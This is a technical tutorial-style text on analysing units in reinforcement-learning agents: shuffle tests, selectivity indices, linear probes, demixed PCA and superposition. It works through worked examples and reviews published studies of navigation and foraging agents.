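Each episode must go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set. Neighbouring time steps are often nearly identical, so if a random split puts step 50 in the fitting set and step 51 in the test set, the model is tested on a state almost the same as one it was fitted to.

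### Shuffles that keep time steps in order

Because neighbouring steps are similar, ordinary significance tests also produce too many false positives. Suppose the tank level is high throughout ten episodes and low throughout another ten, and each episode lasts 100 steps. Suppose also that a unit doesn't respond to the tank level, but its recurrent state settles at a different value in each episode, with a standard deviation of 1 between episodes and almost no variation within them.

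By chance alone, the difference between the two groups' mean activities will have a standard deviation of √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.45. A test that treats the 2,000 steps as independent will estimate it as √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or 0.045, so an ordinary chance difference will look ten standard errors away from zero. Shuffling the 2,000 steps individually gives the same wrong estimate, because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring steps that caused the problem.

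A better shuffle keeps each episode's activations in order and pairs them with the task variables from another episode. The experimenter refits the model after each shuffle and counts how often the shuffled data give an effect at least as large as the real one. If this happens in 4 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

When a variable changes many times within an episode, the experimenter can instead shift its values in time by a random number of steps, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This has no effect on a variable that stays constant, like the tank in this example. It also works badly for a variable that falls steadily, because wrapping creates a jump that never occurs in play.

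If every episode follows the same course, the variables from another episode will fit almost as well as the real ones, and the result will not be significant. This is the right outcome, because such data can't show whether a unit responds to water or to elapsed time.

Swapping all the variables together tests whether the unit responds to any of them. To test the R by S interaction alone, the experimenter fits the model without it and calculates the residuals (the differences between the real and predicted activities). They then swap the residuals between episodes, add them back to the predictions and fit the model again with the interaction included.

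Kimmel and colleagues point out that common shuffles tend to exaggerate significance in tests on many units at once, because they preserve either the correlations between neurons or the smoothness of their activity over time, but not both. To test how stable their population results were, they generated 1,000 artificial data sets that preserved both.

### What selectivity indices hide

Many studies summarise a unit with a selectivity index instead of a regression. A common one divides the difference between the mean activities in two conditions by their sum:

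index = (a − b)/(a + b)

The index ranges from −1 to 1 when activities cannot be negative, and 0 means no preference. The example unit has a mean activity of 2.15 near food and 1.30 elsewhere, so its reward index is (2.15 − 1.30)/(2.15 + 1.30), or 0.25. Its resource index is 0.13 and its location index is 0.12. An experimenter who used 0.2 as the threshold for selectivity would classify it as a pure reward unit, although its activity depends on all three variables.

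The index also hides interactions. If food raises a unit's activity by 1 when the tank is high and lowers it by 1 when the tank is low, the unit's reward index is 0. The index also depends on baseline activity. Adding 10 to all of the example unit's activities would reduce its reward index from 0.25 to 0.04 without changing how much the unit responds to food. When activities can be negative, as they can in many recurrent networks, the index may not mean anything. For example, averages of 0.3 and −0.2 give an index of 5.

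Turning activity into a yes-or-no signal discards even more information. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treated a unit as on when its activity was above 0 and off otherwise. For each unit, they searched for the logical formula that best matched the states where it was on, using a sample of 10,000 states. For one unit in an agent that lands a spacecraft, the best formula combined several ranges of horizontal velocity with the condition that the craft was not slightly left of centre. The earlier example unit's activity is above 0 in all eight conditions, so this method would treat it as always on and find no selectivity.

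A formula containing "and" does not prove that a unit mixes variables nonlinearly before the cut-off. For example, R + L − 1.5 only adds the two variables, but it is above 0 only when the forager is near food and on the right.

High selectivity also does not show that a unit is important. *How Do You Act?* (2020) correlated the activity of single units with a control agent's actions while removing small groups of units. The agent generally earned higher returns when the correlations were less distinct, although one removal that left most units with no clear relation to the actions led to a low return.

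### Comparing the number of shared units with chance

A layer that assigned variables to units at random would still have some shared units, so a high count of them does not by itself show that the network pools its variables. If 80 of 200 units respond to reward and 100 respond to location, and the two responses are independent, the expected number of units that respond to both is 80 × 100/200, or 40. The standard deviation of the count is about 3.5, so anything from 33 to 47 is compatible with chance.

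With 70 shared units, the layer would combine reward and location far more often than chance. The cause might be a group of units that compute value, or just a group that responds strongly to everything. With 5, the layer would keep the variables apart. With 40, a fifth of the layer would be shared, but this would not be evidence that training had pooled or separated the variables.

Kimmel and colleagues used this comparison on 68 units from one monkey and 342 from the other. Each unit was a single neuron or a small group of neurons that the electrode could not separate. They regressed each unit's activity on the size of the offer, the monkey's choice, and the product of the two, which is the reward the monkey could expect. Units that encoded two or more of these variables were much more common than they would be if each unit specialised in one, and their frequency was consistent with the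 variables being assigned to units independently.

Measurement error can make a specialised unit look shared. To guard against this, Kimmel and colleagues resampled the trials 700 times and counted a unit as encoding a variable only if the unit's coefficient for that variable reliably differed from 0. They also repeated the analysis with single neurons, because a recording that combines two specialised neurons looks like one shared unit. Someone studying an agent can skip this second check, since the network's units are already separate.

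The prediction also depends on how many units are counted. If 60 of the 200 units never become active, only 140 can respond to anything, and independence predicts 80 × 100/140, or 57 shared units. An observed count of 57 would match that prediction, but it would look like strong pooling if all 200 units were included. The experimenter should exclude units because their activity never changes, not because they failed both tests. Excluding every unit that failed both tests leaves only units that respond to at least one variable. The overlap then can't exceed the number that independence predicts, so the layer will look specialised even if it isn't.

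### Why the counts depend on thresholds and sample size

The example unit can count as pure or mixed depending on how many states the experimenter records. With the same noise as before, the average effects would typically be this many standard errors away from zero:

| Effect | Size | 16 independent states | 100 independent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.85 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Resource | 0.45 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
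| Location | 0.40 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Reward × resource | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

In about a third of samples of 16 states, with a cut-off of about two standard errors, reward would be the only variable with a significant average effect, and the unit would look like a pure reward unit. With 100 states, the same unit would usually show significant effects of all three variables and an interaction, so it would count as shared. Given enough data, almost any unit in a trained network would pass the test for almost any variable, so a count of shared units means little unless effects must also exceed a minimum size.

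Weak tests can also hide complete sharing. Suppose all 200 units respond to both reward and location, but each test detects a real response only half the time. The experimenter will find about 100 reward units and 100 location units, with about 50 in both groups, which is the overlap expected if the two responses were independent.

Papers use different activity thresholds. Jiang and colleagues analysed only units that were active in more than 5% of states. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* counted a unit as active if its rate passed 5 Hz at any moment, and only a small subset of its units met this threshold. Percentages of shared units are not directly comparable between papers with different thresholds.

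Comparing the regression coefficients directly avoids the need for a cut-off. Kimmel and colleagues plotted each unit's coefficient for one variable against its coefficient for another. Specialised units would lie along the axes, but the neurons did not cluster there. They also calculated how much noise alone would weaken the correlation between two identical sets of coefficients. If repeated measurements of one set correlate at 0.64 and those of the other at 0.81, identical sets will appear to correlate at √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.72. A correlation clearly below this is evidence that the two variables have different patterns across the units.

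### Turns, places and rewards in a maze

In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, Jude and Hennig (2020) looked for units that combine location with reward. Their agent used a 380-unit LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it remembers. The agent walked up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turned left or right, and both arms led back to the start. A tone halfway up the stem indicated which arm had rewards. The agent saw the wall colours but received no direct information about its location.

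The agent first trained to predict the wall colours along set routes. It then learned to predict the reward for each action while continuing to predict colours, and eventually chose the correct arm every time.

The study used two selectivity indices. The turn index compared a unit's activity on the upper stem before right turns with its activity there before left turns. The phase index compared its activity where the tone sounded with its activity at the junction. More units had large phase indices than large turn indices, though the paper shows this only in histograms, without the numbers.

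This result is weaker than it looks because the tone and the junction are at different places. A unit that responds only to location would have a large phase index, and so would a unit that responds only to the tone. The turn index has a similar problem, because a perfectly trained agent always turns the way the tone indicates. A unit with a large turn index could encode the remembered tone, the planned turn or the side where reward is expected. To separate these, the experimenters would have to force the agent to turn the wrong way on some trials. The formulas also don't correct for negative activity, which an LSTM unit can have.

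The stronger evidence for shared units comes from place fields, the parts of the maze where a unit is active. After training, 163 of the 380 units had a place field at the start of the maze. About 97 of these (59.5%) were active there only for rewards on one particular arm, so they combine location with the rewarded side. Jude and Hennig interpret this activity as encoding the destination, but the tone was random and sounded only later, so activity at the start of a run could not predict the next arm. Because the recordings covered the full loop back to the start, the units may instead have encoded the arm that the agent had just left.

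Another 50 units, or 13%, had place fields that moved to the reward sites during reward training. Such a unit might be tracking value, proximity to reward or a location that has become important. Moving the reward again after training would help distinguish these possibilities, as it did for the mouse place cells that Sosa and colleagues recorded.

All these counts depend on the definition of a place field. Jude and Hennig counted as a field any connected area where a unit's activity, averaged over one left run and one right run, exceeded 30% of its peak. A unit with an activity of 1.0 at the reward and 0.35 at the start would count as having a field at the start. The study also did not compare the overlap with chance, which would require knowing the share of all units that depended on the rewarded arm.

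### Vector and transition units

Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, used more agents and a design that separated the variables better. They trained 20 agents with PPO, each with 100 LSTM units, to find a goal on an 8 by 8 grid. Every trial had a new map, and the agent had only rough estimates of where the goal and a few landmarks were. The agent could move by choosing a direction, such as up, which Lan and colleagues call a vector-based strategy, or by choosing a neighbouring square by its identity, which they call a transition-based strategy.

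To classify the units, they tested each agent on four maps with two landmarks each, for 1,000 trials per map. Each landmark position appeared on two of the maps, so location and landmarks varied separately. They averaged each unit's activity at every square, which gave 256 values per unit, and smoothed the averages across neighbouring squares. They then used an analysis of variance (here, a regression with categories) to test whether activity depended on the quadrant of the grid, on being on or next to a landmark, or on the interaction between the two.

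| Type of unit | Test result | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Only quadrant matters | 22.9% |
| Landmark | Only landmarks matter | 6.4% |
| Conjunctive | Both matter, or they interact | 65.8% |

The conjunctive group includes both linear and nonlinear mixing, so the 65.8% figure does not show how much of each there was. It is also close to the 64.0% expected if responses to location and landmarks were independent, assuming that every conjunctive unit responds to both variables, so that 88.7% of units respond to location and 72.2% to landmarks. With 2,000 units, the excess of 1.8 percentage points would be statistically significant if the units were independent of one another, but pooling the agents could produce it if some agents had more responsive units than others. The smoothing also makes neighbouring values similar, so the analysis may find too many effects.

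Lan and colleagues then grouped units by how well their activity explained the agent's preferences among actions. In each agent, they labelled the ten units most related to choosing directions as vector units and the ten most related to choosing squares as transition units. (One figure caption gives 20 units per group, but the total in their statistical test is consistent with ten per group.) Vector units were more likely than the others to be spatial, while transition units were more likely to be conjunctive or to respond only to landmarks.

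Setting the vector units to zero did more damage than removing the transition units when the agents could choose only directions, and less damage when they could choose only squares. The two groups therefore specialised to some extent in different kinds of action, even though most units in the layer responded to both location and landmarks.

### Value, satiety and time to food

The agents in Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, had to eat to survive in a three-dimensional world based on the game Doom. Unlike the two navigation agents, they had to maintain a resource, their satiety, which ran from 0 to 100 and fell steadily. The reward at every frame equalled the current satiety. Some objects were nourishing and others poisonous, and the agents had to tell them apart by sight.

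The study compared agents with and without memory, and with and without a direct reading of their own satiety. The experimenters trained each type three times. They then regressed the critic's estimate of value on satiety, on the time until the next meal, and on both together. They used 100,000 frames and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

Satiety predicted value estimates well in agents that received a satiety reading. It did not predict them in agents with neither a reading nor memory, which had no way to determine how full they were. In those agents, the time until the next meal was the better predictor. Agents with memory but no reading had learned to estimate their satiety, and satiety predicted their value estimates too.

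Together, the two variables explained around three quarters of the variance in value for agents with a satiety reading but no memory. They explained only a moderate share for agents with memory, so those agents' value estimates must also have depended on something else. Location is one possibility, but the regression did not include it.

The model also had no interaction between satiety and time to food. We would expect one because satiety cannot exceed 100, so a meal is worth less to an agent that is nearly full. Consistent with this, agents with a satiety reading often paused in front of food until they had room for it. These pauses make the time until the next meal depend partly on satiety, so the two predictors are not independent. Using states in which satiety and distance to food vary separately would solve both problems.

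Sokoloski and colleagues measured the critic's output but not the activity of its individual units. The output was a weighted sum of the last layer's activity, so it would be the same whether one unit encoded both satiety and time to food or two units each encoded one of them.

None of these studies measures reward, location and resources in the same units of one agent:

| Study | Reward | Location | Resources | Where measured |
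|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jude and Hennig | Rewarded arm | Place in the maze | None | Single units |
| Lan and colleagues | Not in the unit classification | Quadrant | None | Single units |
| Sokoloski and colleagues | Value and time to food | Not measured | Satiety | Critic's output |

The Crafter agent would suit this measurement well because it has rewards to collect, places to reach and supplies to maintain. The experimenters could reuse the edited states and record every unit in the last layer as well as the critic's output.

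## Reading variables from the whole layer

The earlier pair of shared units kept reward and location apart by giving them directions at right angles, but right angles are not necessary. Let r be 1 if food is near and x be 1 if the forager is in the right half of the corridor; otherwise each is 0. Suppose two units follow these equations:

u₁ = 2r + x
u₂ = r + x

Any single-unit test would classify both units as shared, but u₁ − u₂ equals r, and 2u₂ − u₁ equals x. The variables can be separated because they affect the units in different proportions. Reward adds the pattern (2, 1) to the layer's activity, and location adds (1, 1). A layer with hundreds of units can hold many variables this way, as long as no variable's pattern is a weighted sum of the others.

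The drawback is sensitivity to noise. The two patterns are only 18 degrees apart, so the reward readout is a small difference between two similar numbers. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the reward readout has a standard deviation of 0.14, about three times what it would be if the patterns had the same lengths but were at right angles.

### Fitting a linear probe

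In a real agent, nobody knows the patterns in advance, so the experimenter estimates the readout from data. A linear probe predicts a task variable y from the activations a₁ to aₙ of a layer:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The experimenter chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + αΣwᵢ²

The first sum measures the error over the recorded states. The second is a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe on 512 units could match the labels of 300 states exactly, even if the labels were random.

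The experimenter divides the episodes into three groups, fits the weights on the first, chooses α on the second and measures the error on the third. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions that do only as well as always predicting the mean, and negative for worse ones. The variables still have to vary separately across the states, because otherwise a location probe can score well using only the layer's information about water.

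A score means little without baselines. Suppose the forager can see markings that show its location but has no gauge on its tank, and the probes give these scores:

| Probe fitted to | Location | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent's layer | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The same layer before training | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Recent observations | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Trained agent's layer, shuffled labels | −0.02 | −0.03 |

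The location score is higher but less interesting, because the observations already contained the location and even a layer with random weights passes most of its input along. The water score is evidence that the agent learned to keep track of the tank during training.

The untrained network should process the same recorded observations as the trained one, because its own play would produce different states. For a recurrent agent, the observation baseline should include observations from earlier steps, since even an untrained recurrent layer retains some information about them. The shuffle should swap labels between whole episodes, as in the single-unit tests. If the shuffled score is well above 0, either information is leaking between the fitting and test episodes or all the episodes follow much the same course.

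Repeating the procedure at every layer, as researchers did with the Heist agent, shows where a variable becomes easy to read. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues) extends linear probes to variables that are themselves functions, such as a value function.

### Information that the agent may not use

A successful probe shows that a variable is present in the layer, but the agent's later layers may not use it. Suppose the critic computes value as a₁ + a₂, and changing the colour of the corridor's walls raises a₁ by 1 and lowers a₂ by 1. A probe can recover the colour exactly, but the colour cancels out of the value. To find out whether the agent uses a variable, the experimenter has to change the activations and watch what the agent does.

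A failed linear probe is ambiguous too, because the layer may encode the variable in a form that only a nonlinear probe can decode. For example, the size of one activation may encode both the target and the water level. However, a flexible enough probe can compute variables that the network never computed, such as the forager's value, which the probe could work out from the forager's location and water level.

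### The angle between two readouts

Once there is a probe for each variable, the experimenter can compare their weights. The cosine of the angle between the reward weights w and the location weights v is

cos θ = (w · v)/(|w||v|)

where w · v is the sum of the products of matching weights. Suppose both have been scaled to length 1 and their cosine is 0.3. Pushing the layer's activity by 2 along the reward direction then raises the reward readout by 2 and the location readout by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. To raise reward by 2 and leave location alone, the experimenter can add 2.2w − 0.66v. The reward readout rises by 2.2 − 0.66 × 0.3, or 2.0, and the location readout changes by 2.2 × 0.3 − 0.66, which is 0.

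A cosine near 0 is weak evidence that training separated the variables. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.04 for 512 units, so nearly all random pairs are close to right angles. But if the layer's activity stays within ten of those dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.32, and a cosine of 0.3 could easily occur by chance.

The angle also does not show whether the variables share units. The directions for reward and location are at right angles if each variable has its own unit, but also if both variables use the same two units, with weights (0.8, −0.6) for one and (0.6, 0.8) for the other. Taking the absolute value of every weight before computing the cosine distinguishes these cases, giving 0 for the separate units and 0.96 for the shared ones. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed weights give about 0.64, which is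 the baseline for comparison.

### Decoding reward at different water levels

Another test is to fit a reward probe using only states with a high tank and evaluate it on states with a low tank. If reward has the same direction at both levels, the probe should work almost as well on the low-tank states.

Suppose instead that food moves the activity by 1 along one direction when the tank is high and by 1 along another when it is low, and that the cosine between these directions is 0.2. A probe that gives 1 for food and 0 for no food when the tank is high will give 0.2 and 0 when it is low. With a cut-off of 0.5, it will never detect food when the tank is low. A single probe fitted to all the states could still give 1 for food at both levels and score well overall, even though the directions differ.

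Transfer can also fail when the direction for reward stays the same. A low tank might shift all the readouts down by 0.6. The probe would then give 0.4 for food and −0.6 for no food, and miss the food every time. Refitting only the constant b on the new states corrects this. The experimenter should also run the test in reverse, from low tank to high, because one set of states may contain more noise than the other.

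### Demixed principal component analysis

Demixed principal component analysis looks for separate directions for all the variables at once. It starts with the layer's average activity in each combination of conditions. For u₁ and u₂, these averages are (0, 0) with neither variable, (2, 1) with reward, (1, 1) with location and (3, 2) with both. The method splits the averages into parts that depend on reward, on location and on their interaction. Reward accounts for 71% of the variance, location for 29% and the interaction for none.

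Ordinary principal component analysis ignores the variables and finds the direction with the most variance. In this example, that is roughly 0.85u₁ + 0.53u₂, which captures 98% of the variance but equals 2.2r + 1.4x, a mixture of the two. The demixed version finds a readout D and a pattern F for each part by minimising

‖Xₚ − FDX‖²

where X contains all the averages with the overall mean subtracted, and Xₚ contains one part of them. For reward, D is (1, −1), F is (2, 1) and the error is 0.

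The method returns a reward component whether or not the layer carries reward, so the experimenter should test the components on new episodes and against shuffled labels. The method can also split one quantity into several. For example, if a layer carries only the forager's value, and the forager is on square 2 or 4 with one or five units of water, the method attributes 52% of the variance to location, 24% to water and 24% to their interaction. All three parts have the same pattern F across the layer's units, which reveals that they come from a single quantity.

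### Why a probe's direction may not drive behaviour

The difference between D and F matters when editing an agent. The reward probe has weights (1, −1), so its weight on u₂ is negative even though reward makes u₂ more active. The negative weight cancels the effect of location. Adding (1, −1) to the activity raises the reward readout by 2 but lowers the location readout by 3. It also moves the two units in opposite directions, although they normally tend to rise together. Adding the pattern (2, 1) instead raises the reward readout by 1 and leaves the location readout unchanged.

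If a variable does not vary together with the others in the recorded states, its pattern can be calculated from its probe:

F = Cw/Var(ŷ)

C is the covariance matrix of the units. In the four states above, Cw is (0.5, 0.25) and the variance of the readout is 0.25, so dividing Cw by the variance gives (2, 1). If reward and location are correlated, the pattern computed for reward includes some of location's pattern.

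Even the right pattern may have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a layer holds two copies of the water level, a noisy one that the actor uses and a clean one that no later layer uses. The probe will rely mostly on the clean copy, because it is fitted without the later layers' weights, which determine which directions change the agent's actions.

### How the training objective affects what a probe can read

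In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) probed agents that forage in an arena of 96 by 96 squares and see only the 9 by 11 squares around them. They trained the agents with PPO, and the actor and critic shared a recurrent layer of 512 units. The agents had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The reward at each step depended on how many of an agent's four supplies (health, food, water and energy) were above half.

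A separate ridge probe for each time interval used the layer's current activity to predict the agent's past or future position. The probes recovered allocentric position, measured from the agent's starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They predicted egocentric position, measured relative to the agent's body, no better than chance.

However, the agents were trained not only to earn reward but also to predict their position, using an extra output from the same recurrent layer. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this second objective, allocentric decoding fell to chance as well. Training on reward alone was therefore not enough to make position decodable. Agents without the extra objective did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns changed little. They may have navigated without tracking their position, or tracked it in a form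 that a linear probe could not read.

The controls were also limited to one baseline, the agent's average displacement, with no comparison to an untrained network or raw observations. Each probe used the first 75% of every episode for fitting and the last 25% for testing, so both sets contained the same arenas. Some of the apparent planning could be momentum, because an agent that is walking east will probably be further east 50 steps later.

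Judging by the probe weights, overlapping groups of units contributed to past and future position. The overlap shrank at longer intervals, especially in networks with 90% of their connections pruned. But a probe can put weight on a unit just to cancel something else, as with u₂, and past and future position are the same kind of variable. The recordings also included food, water, energy and the critic's value, so the same procedure could test whether the units that carry position also carry resources. Reward would be harder to separate from resources, because the game calculates reward from them.

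PPO may partly explain why position was unreadable without help. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared PPO with DQN (deep Q-network), which learns the value of each action and has no separate policy. They trained one network with each algorithm to find the goal in a labyrinth with six two-way choices. The networks had the same layers up to their outputs, and both learned to solve the labyrinth.

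Halvagal and colleagues recorded the network's activity for every state, subtracted the mean and computed the cosine between the activity vectors for every pair of states. Some pairs are structurally equivalent, meaning that relabeling the actions turns one state into the other, as in a mirror image. Other pairs share only the same best action. In the DQN network, structurally equivalent states had similar activity, but states that shared only a best action did not. In the PPO network, it was the other way round.

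The two groupings overlap too little to explain this. Only 2.4% of state pairs were structurally equivalent, while 30% shared a best action, and only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were structurally equivalent. But 62% of structurally equivalent pairs shared a best action, which accounts for a slight similarity between same-action states in the DQN network.

DQN also learns from stored past experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy does. To check whether this explained the difference between their networks, the experimenters trained a third algorithm, SARSA(n), which learns values like DQN but from its current policy's experience. In a smaller version of the labyrinth, SARSA(n)'s network resembled DQN's. The contrast between DQN and PPO was less clear in other games. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both DQN and PPO had similar activity for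 states with the same action, but only DQN had similar activity for mirror images. In Pong, DQN's activity was only slightly more similar for mirror images than for random pairs.

If PPO tends to merge states that require the same action, location could be hard to read wherever many places require the same move. This would fit the result from the foraging agents, but the labyrinth networks had no recurrent layer and did not have to remember their location.

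The labyrinth study cannot show whether any unit is shared, because it compares states by cosine similarity, which does not change when a layer's activity is rotated. For example, if one unit encoded reward (r) and another encoded location (x), the similarities would be exactly the same as if the two units encoded the mixtures 0.8r + 0.6x and −0.6r + 0.8x.

### From a low-dimensional surface to single units

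Researchers can also describe a layer by the shape of its activity. *Geometry of abstract learned knowledge in the hippocampus* (Nieh, Schottdorf et al., 2021) recorded hippocampal neurons in mice that ran along a virtual track with towers on both sides and had to turn towards the side with more towers. Individual neurons jointly encoded the mouse's position and the evidence so far (the difference between the two tower counts). *Geometry of abstract learned knowledge in deep RL agents* (Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir et al., 2024) trained agents on the same task and found that their activity could be described by a low-dimensional manifold (a possibly curved surface) spanned by the task variables.

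A surface like this shows that a few variables account for much of the layer's activity, but not whether individual units encode one variable or several. Suppose 100 units follow position and another 100 follow evidence. The activity lies on a two-dimensional surface, as it would if all 200 units mixed the two variables. Some untrained networks would also produce a simple surface, because if a network's inputs depend on only two quantities, its activity has little else to reflect. The joint coding in single mouse neurons was a separate finding and can't be assumed to hold for the agents.

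Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel give a reason to expect separate directions. They report experiments and proofs in which agents that optimally solve many evidence-accumulation tasks come to represent the underlying variables along nearly perpendicular directions. This result is also about directions, so it doesn't show whether the variables share units.

An earlier paper, *Characterizing neural activity in cognitively inspired RL agents* (Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj, 2023), examined individual units in agents trained on a simplified version of the towers task. Some agents had a built-in evidence map, in which each unit is most active at a particular difference between the counts. Others had a GRU, a standard recurrent layer with learned gates, and earned an average of 9.98 out of 10 points. In some cases, the GRU units came to resemble those in the built-in map. Such units carry evidence,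 but showing that they are shared would require testing whether their response to evidence also changes with position.

*Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) counted units on a larger scale. Mice used a joystick to move an object to a reward zone in the centre of an arena, and actor-critic agents learned a simulated version of the task. The researchers trained 1,620 agent designs four times each. They called a unit a value unit if its activity across the arena matched the value function better than chance, and a policy unit if its preferred direction matched the agent's usual movements where the unit was most active.

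Agents that performed well had many units of both kinds, and the proportions were highest in deep networks that the actor and critic shared. In four trained agents, silencing more units of either kind worsened performance. To separate value from location, the study also made one side of the reward zone more rewarding, and the agents' spatial activity shifted towards that side.

These counts do not show how many units were both value and policy units, or whether the overlap differed from chance. Suhaimi and colleagues note that value and policy competed in the shared networks. This might mean that many units served only one of the two, but competition alone does not establish that.

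In the study's mice, 74% of task-related neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning that their activity depended on more than one task variable, such as the object's position and its velocity. The resemblance between the mice and the agents was modest for value: 22.9% of the mouse neurons with spatial tuning matched the value function, compared with 17.9% expected by chance. For policy, the figures were 17.4% and 5.6%. The regression that produced the 74% figure would work just as well on the agents' units and would show directly how many of them are shared between variables.

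## Separating shared units into features, and explaining why they are shared

A unit can respond to both reward and location for different reasons, and the right next step depends on which one applies. If the layer has only rotated the variables, so that each lies along a direction spanning several units, a linear readout will separate them. If the layer holds more features than it has dimensions, no linear readout will recover them all. If the unit tracks a single quantity that depends on both reward and location, it has no separate reward and location features to extract.

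### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What the experimenter should find |
|---|---|
| Superposition | The reading of one feature changes when others are active, and features that share units are seldom active together in play |
| Rotated directions | Linear readouts recover every variable in every combination |
| A conjunction that the task needs | The effect of one variable depends on another, and such units are rarer in agents trained on a task that doesn't need the combination |
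| Mixing by default | The network already has about as many shared units before training |
| One quantity that the observer has split in two | The unit's activity stays the same whenever that quantity does, even if the separate variables change |

Mixing by default can arise from random initial weights. Suppose a unit's initial weights on reward and location are drawn from the same normal distribution. The chance that one weight is at least ten times the other is only 13%, so about 87% of units will respond noticeably to both variables. This mixture may remain after training, because if the next layer's weights can undo it, the agent earns no extra reward by separating the variables into different units.

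The mixing may also be arbitrary, as it is in a layer without a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the activity of such a layer and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The layer's individual units are therefore no more meaningful than any other set of axes. A ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately, which can encourage features to line up with units.

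The same number of shared units can have several explanations. In the recurrent network that followed a task rule, some units responded to both the rule and the stimuli. The task required the network to combine them, but a network with random weights would also have units that respond to both. Running the untrained network on the same inputs would show how much of the sharing came from training. A second agent is a better control for units that respond to a conjunction of variables. If the forager with two food patches is instead trained with the food always in the east, it does not need a unit that fires only after a meal in the east, and such units should become less common.

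The best way to test whether a unit represents a single underlying quantity is to hold that quantity constant while changing the separate variables, as in the earlier pair of states with different locations and meals but the same value. If the unit's activity changes, the unit represents something besides that quantity.

### When training favours superposition

To find out when superposition arises, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. Each feature was 0 with probability S and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The networks computed

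h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of features, h is the compressed version and x′ is the restored one. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

In one experiment, networks had to represent 20 features in five dimensions. A network without a ReLU kept only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. A network with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became sparser, it represented more of them along overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

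Suppose one unit has to represent two features, food and a spring. Each is in view with probability p, independently of the other, and has a random strength between 0 and 1 when it is. If the unit stores the strength of the food and ignores the spring, the best guess for the spring is its average, and the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. Alternatively, the unit can store food minus spring, so that positive values mean food and negative values mean a spring. This gives both strengths exactly unless both are in view, and the expected squared error is p²/3.

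| Chance that each is in view | Error if the unit stores only food | Error if the unit stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |

Sharing the unit is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. When Elhage and colleagues varied how sparse the features were and how much the second one mattered, the trained networks also switched abruptly between not representing the second feature, giving it its own dimension, and storing it in superposition.

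They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. In the earlier example with food, spring and empty tank spaced 120 degrees apart, each scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. Features in the trained networks tended to cluster at these and a few other fractions. In a real agent, the experimenter has to estimate the directions first, and will overestimate D if some features are missing from the list.

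Correlations between features affected which ones shared a dimension. When features occurred together, the networks tended to represent them at right angles to each other. If there was not enough room, the networks placed them close together, and with still less room merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

If superposition explains an agent's shared units, two objects that the agent never sees together should share units more often than two that it usually sees together. The experimenter should measure co-occurrence in the play that the agent was trained on, because a factorial set removes the correlations that shaped the layer. The factorial set is still useful for measuring interference because it includes combinations that were rare in training.

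When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, many units came to represent a single feature. As features became sparser, more units represented several features, and some layers had units of both kinds. The networks had ten features and five units, and for each level of sparsity they reported the best of 1,000 trained networks, so an ordinary training run might produce a messier arrangement. They also say it is very unclear how far any of this extends to real networks.

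Superposition is not an obvious explanation for a unit that mixes reward, location and water. A layer of 512 units has plenty of room for three variables. These variables are also not sparse, because the forager always has a location and a water level. Superposition is more plausible if the layer also represents hundreds of visual features, or if it represents each place as a separate feature, which would rarely be active.

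### Finding patterns without labels

A probe needs a label for every state, so it can only find variables that somebody thought to record. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for patterns in the activations alone. The experimenter puts the activations in a matrix A, with a row for each state and a column for each unit, and approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ ZF

Each row of F is a pattern across the units, and Z gives the amount of each pattern in each state. The method minimises the squared error while keeping every entry of Z and F non-negative. A must also be non-negative, as it is after a ReLU. Because the patterns cannot cancel each other, they often correspond to recognisable parts of the input.

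For a convolutional layer, each position in each image can have its own row, so a thousand images and a layer with 32 channels and 8 by 8 positions give a matrix of 64,000 rows and 32 columns. In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* used the method on its CoinRun agent to reduce a layer's many channels to a few patterns that people could inspect.

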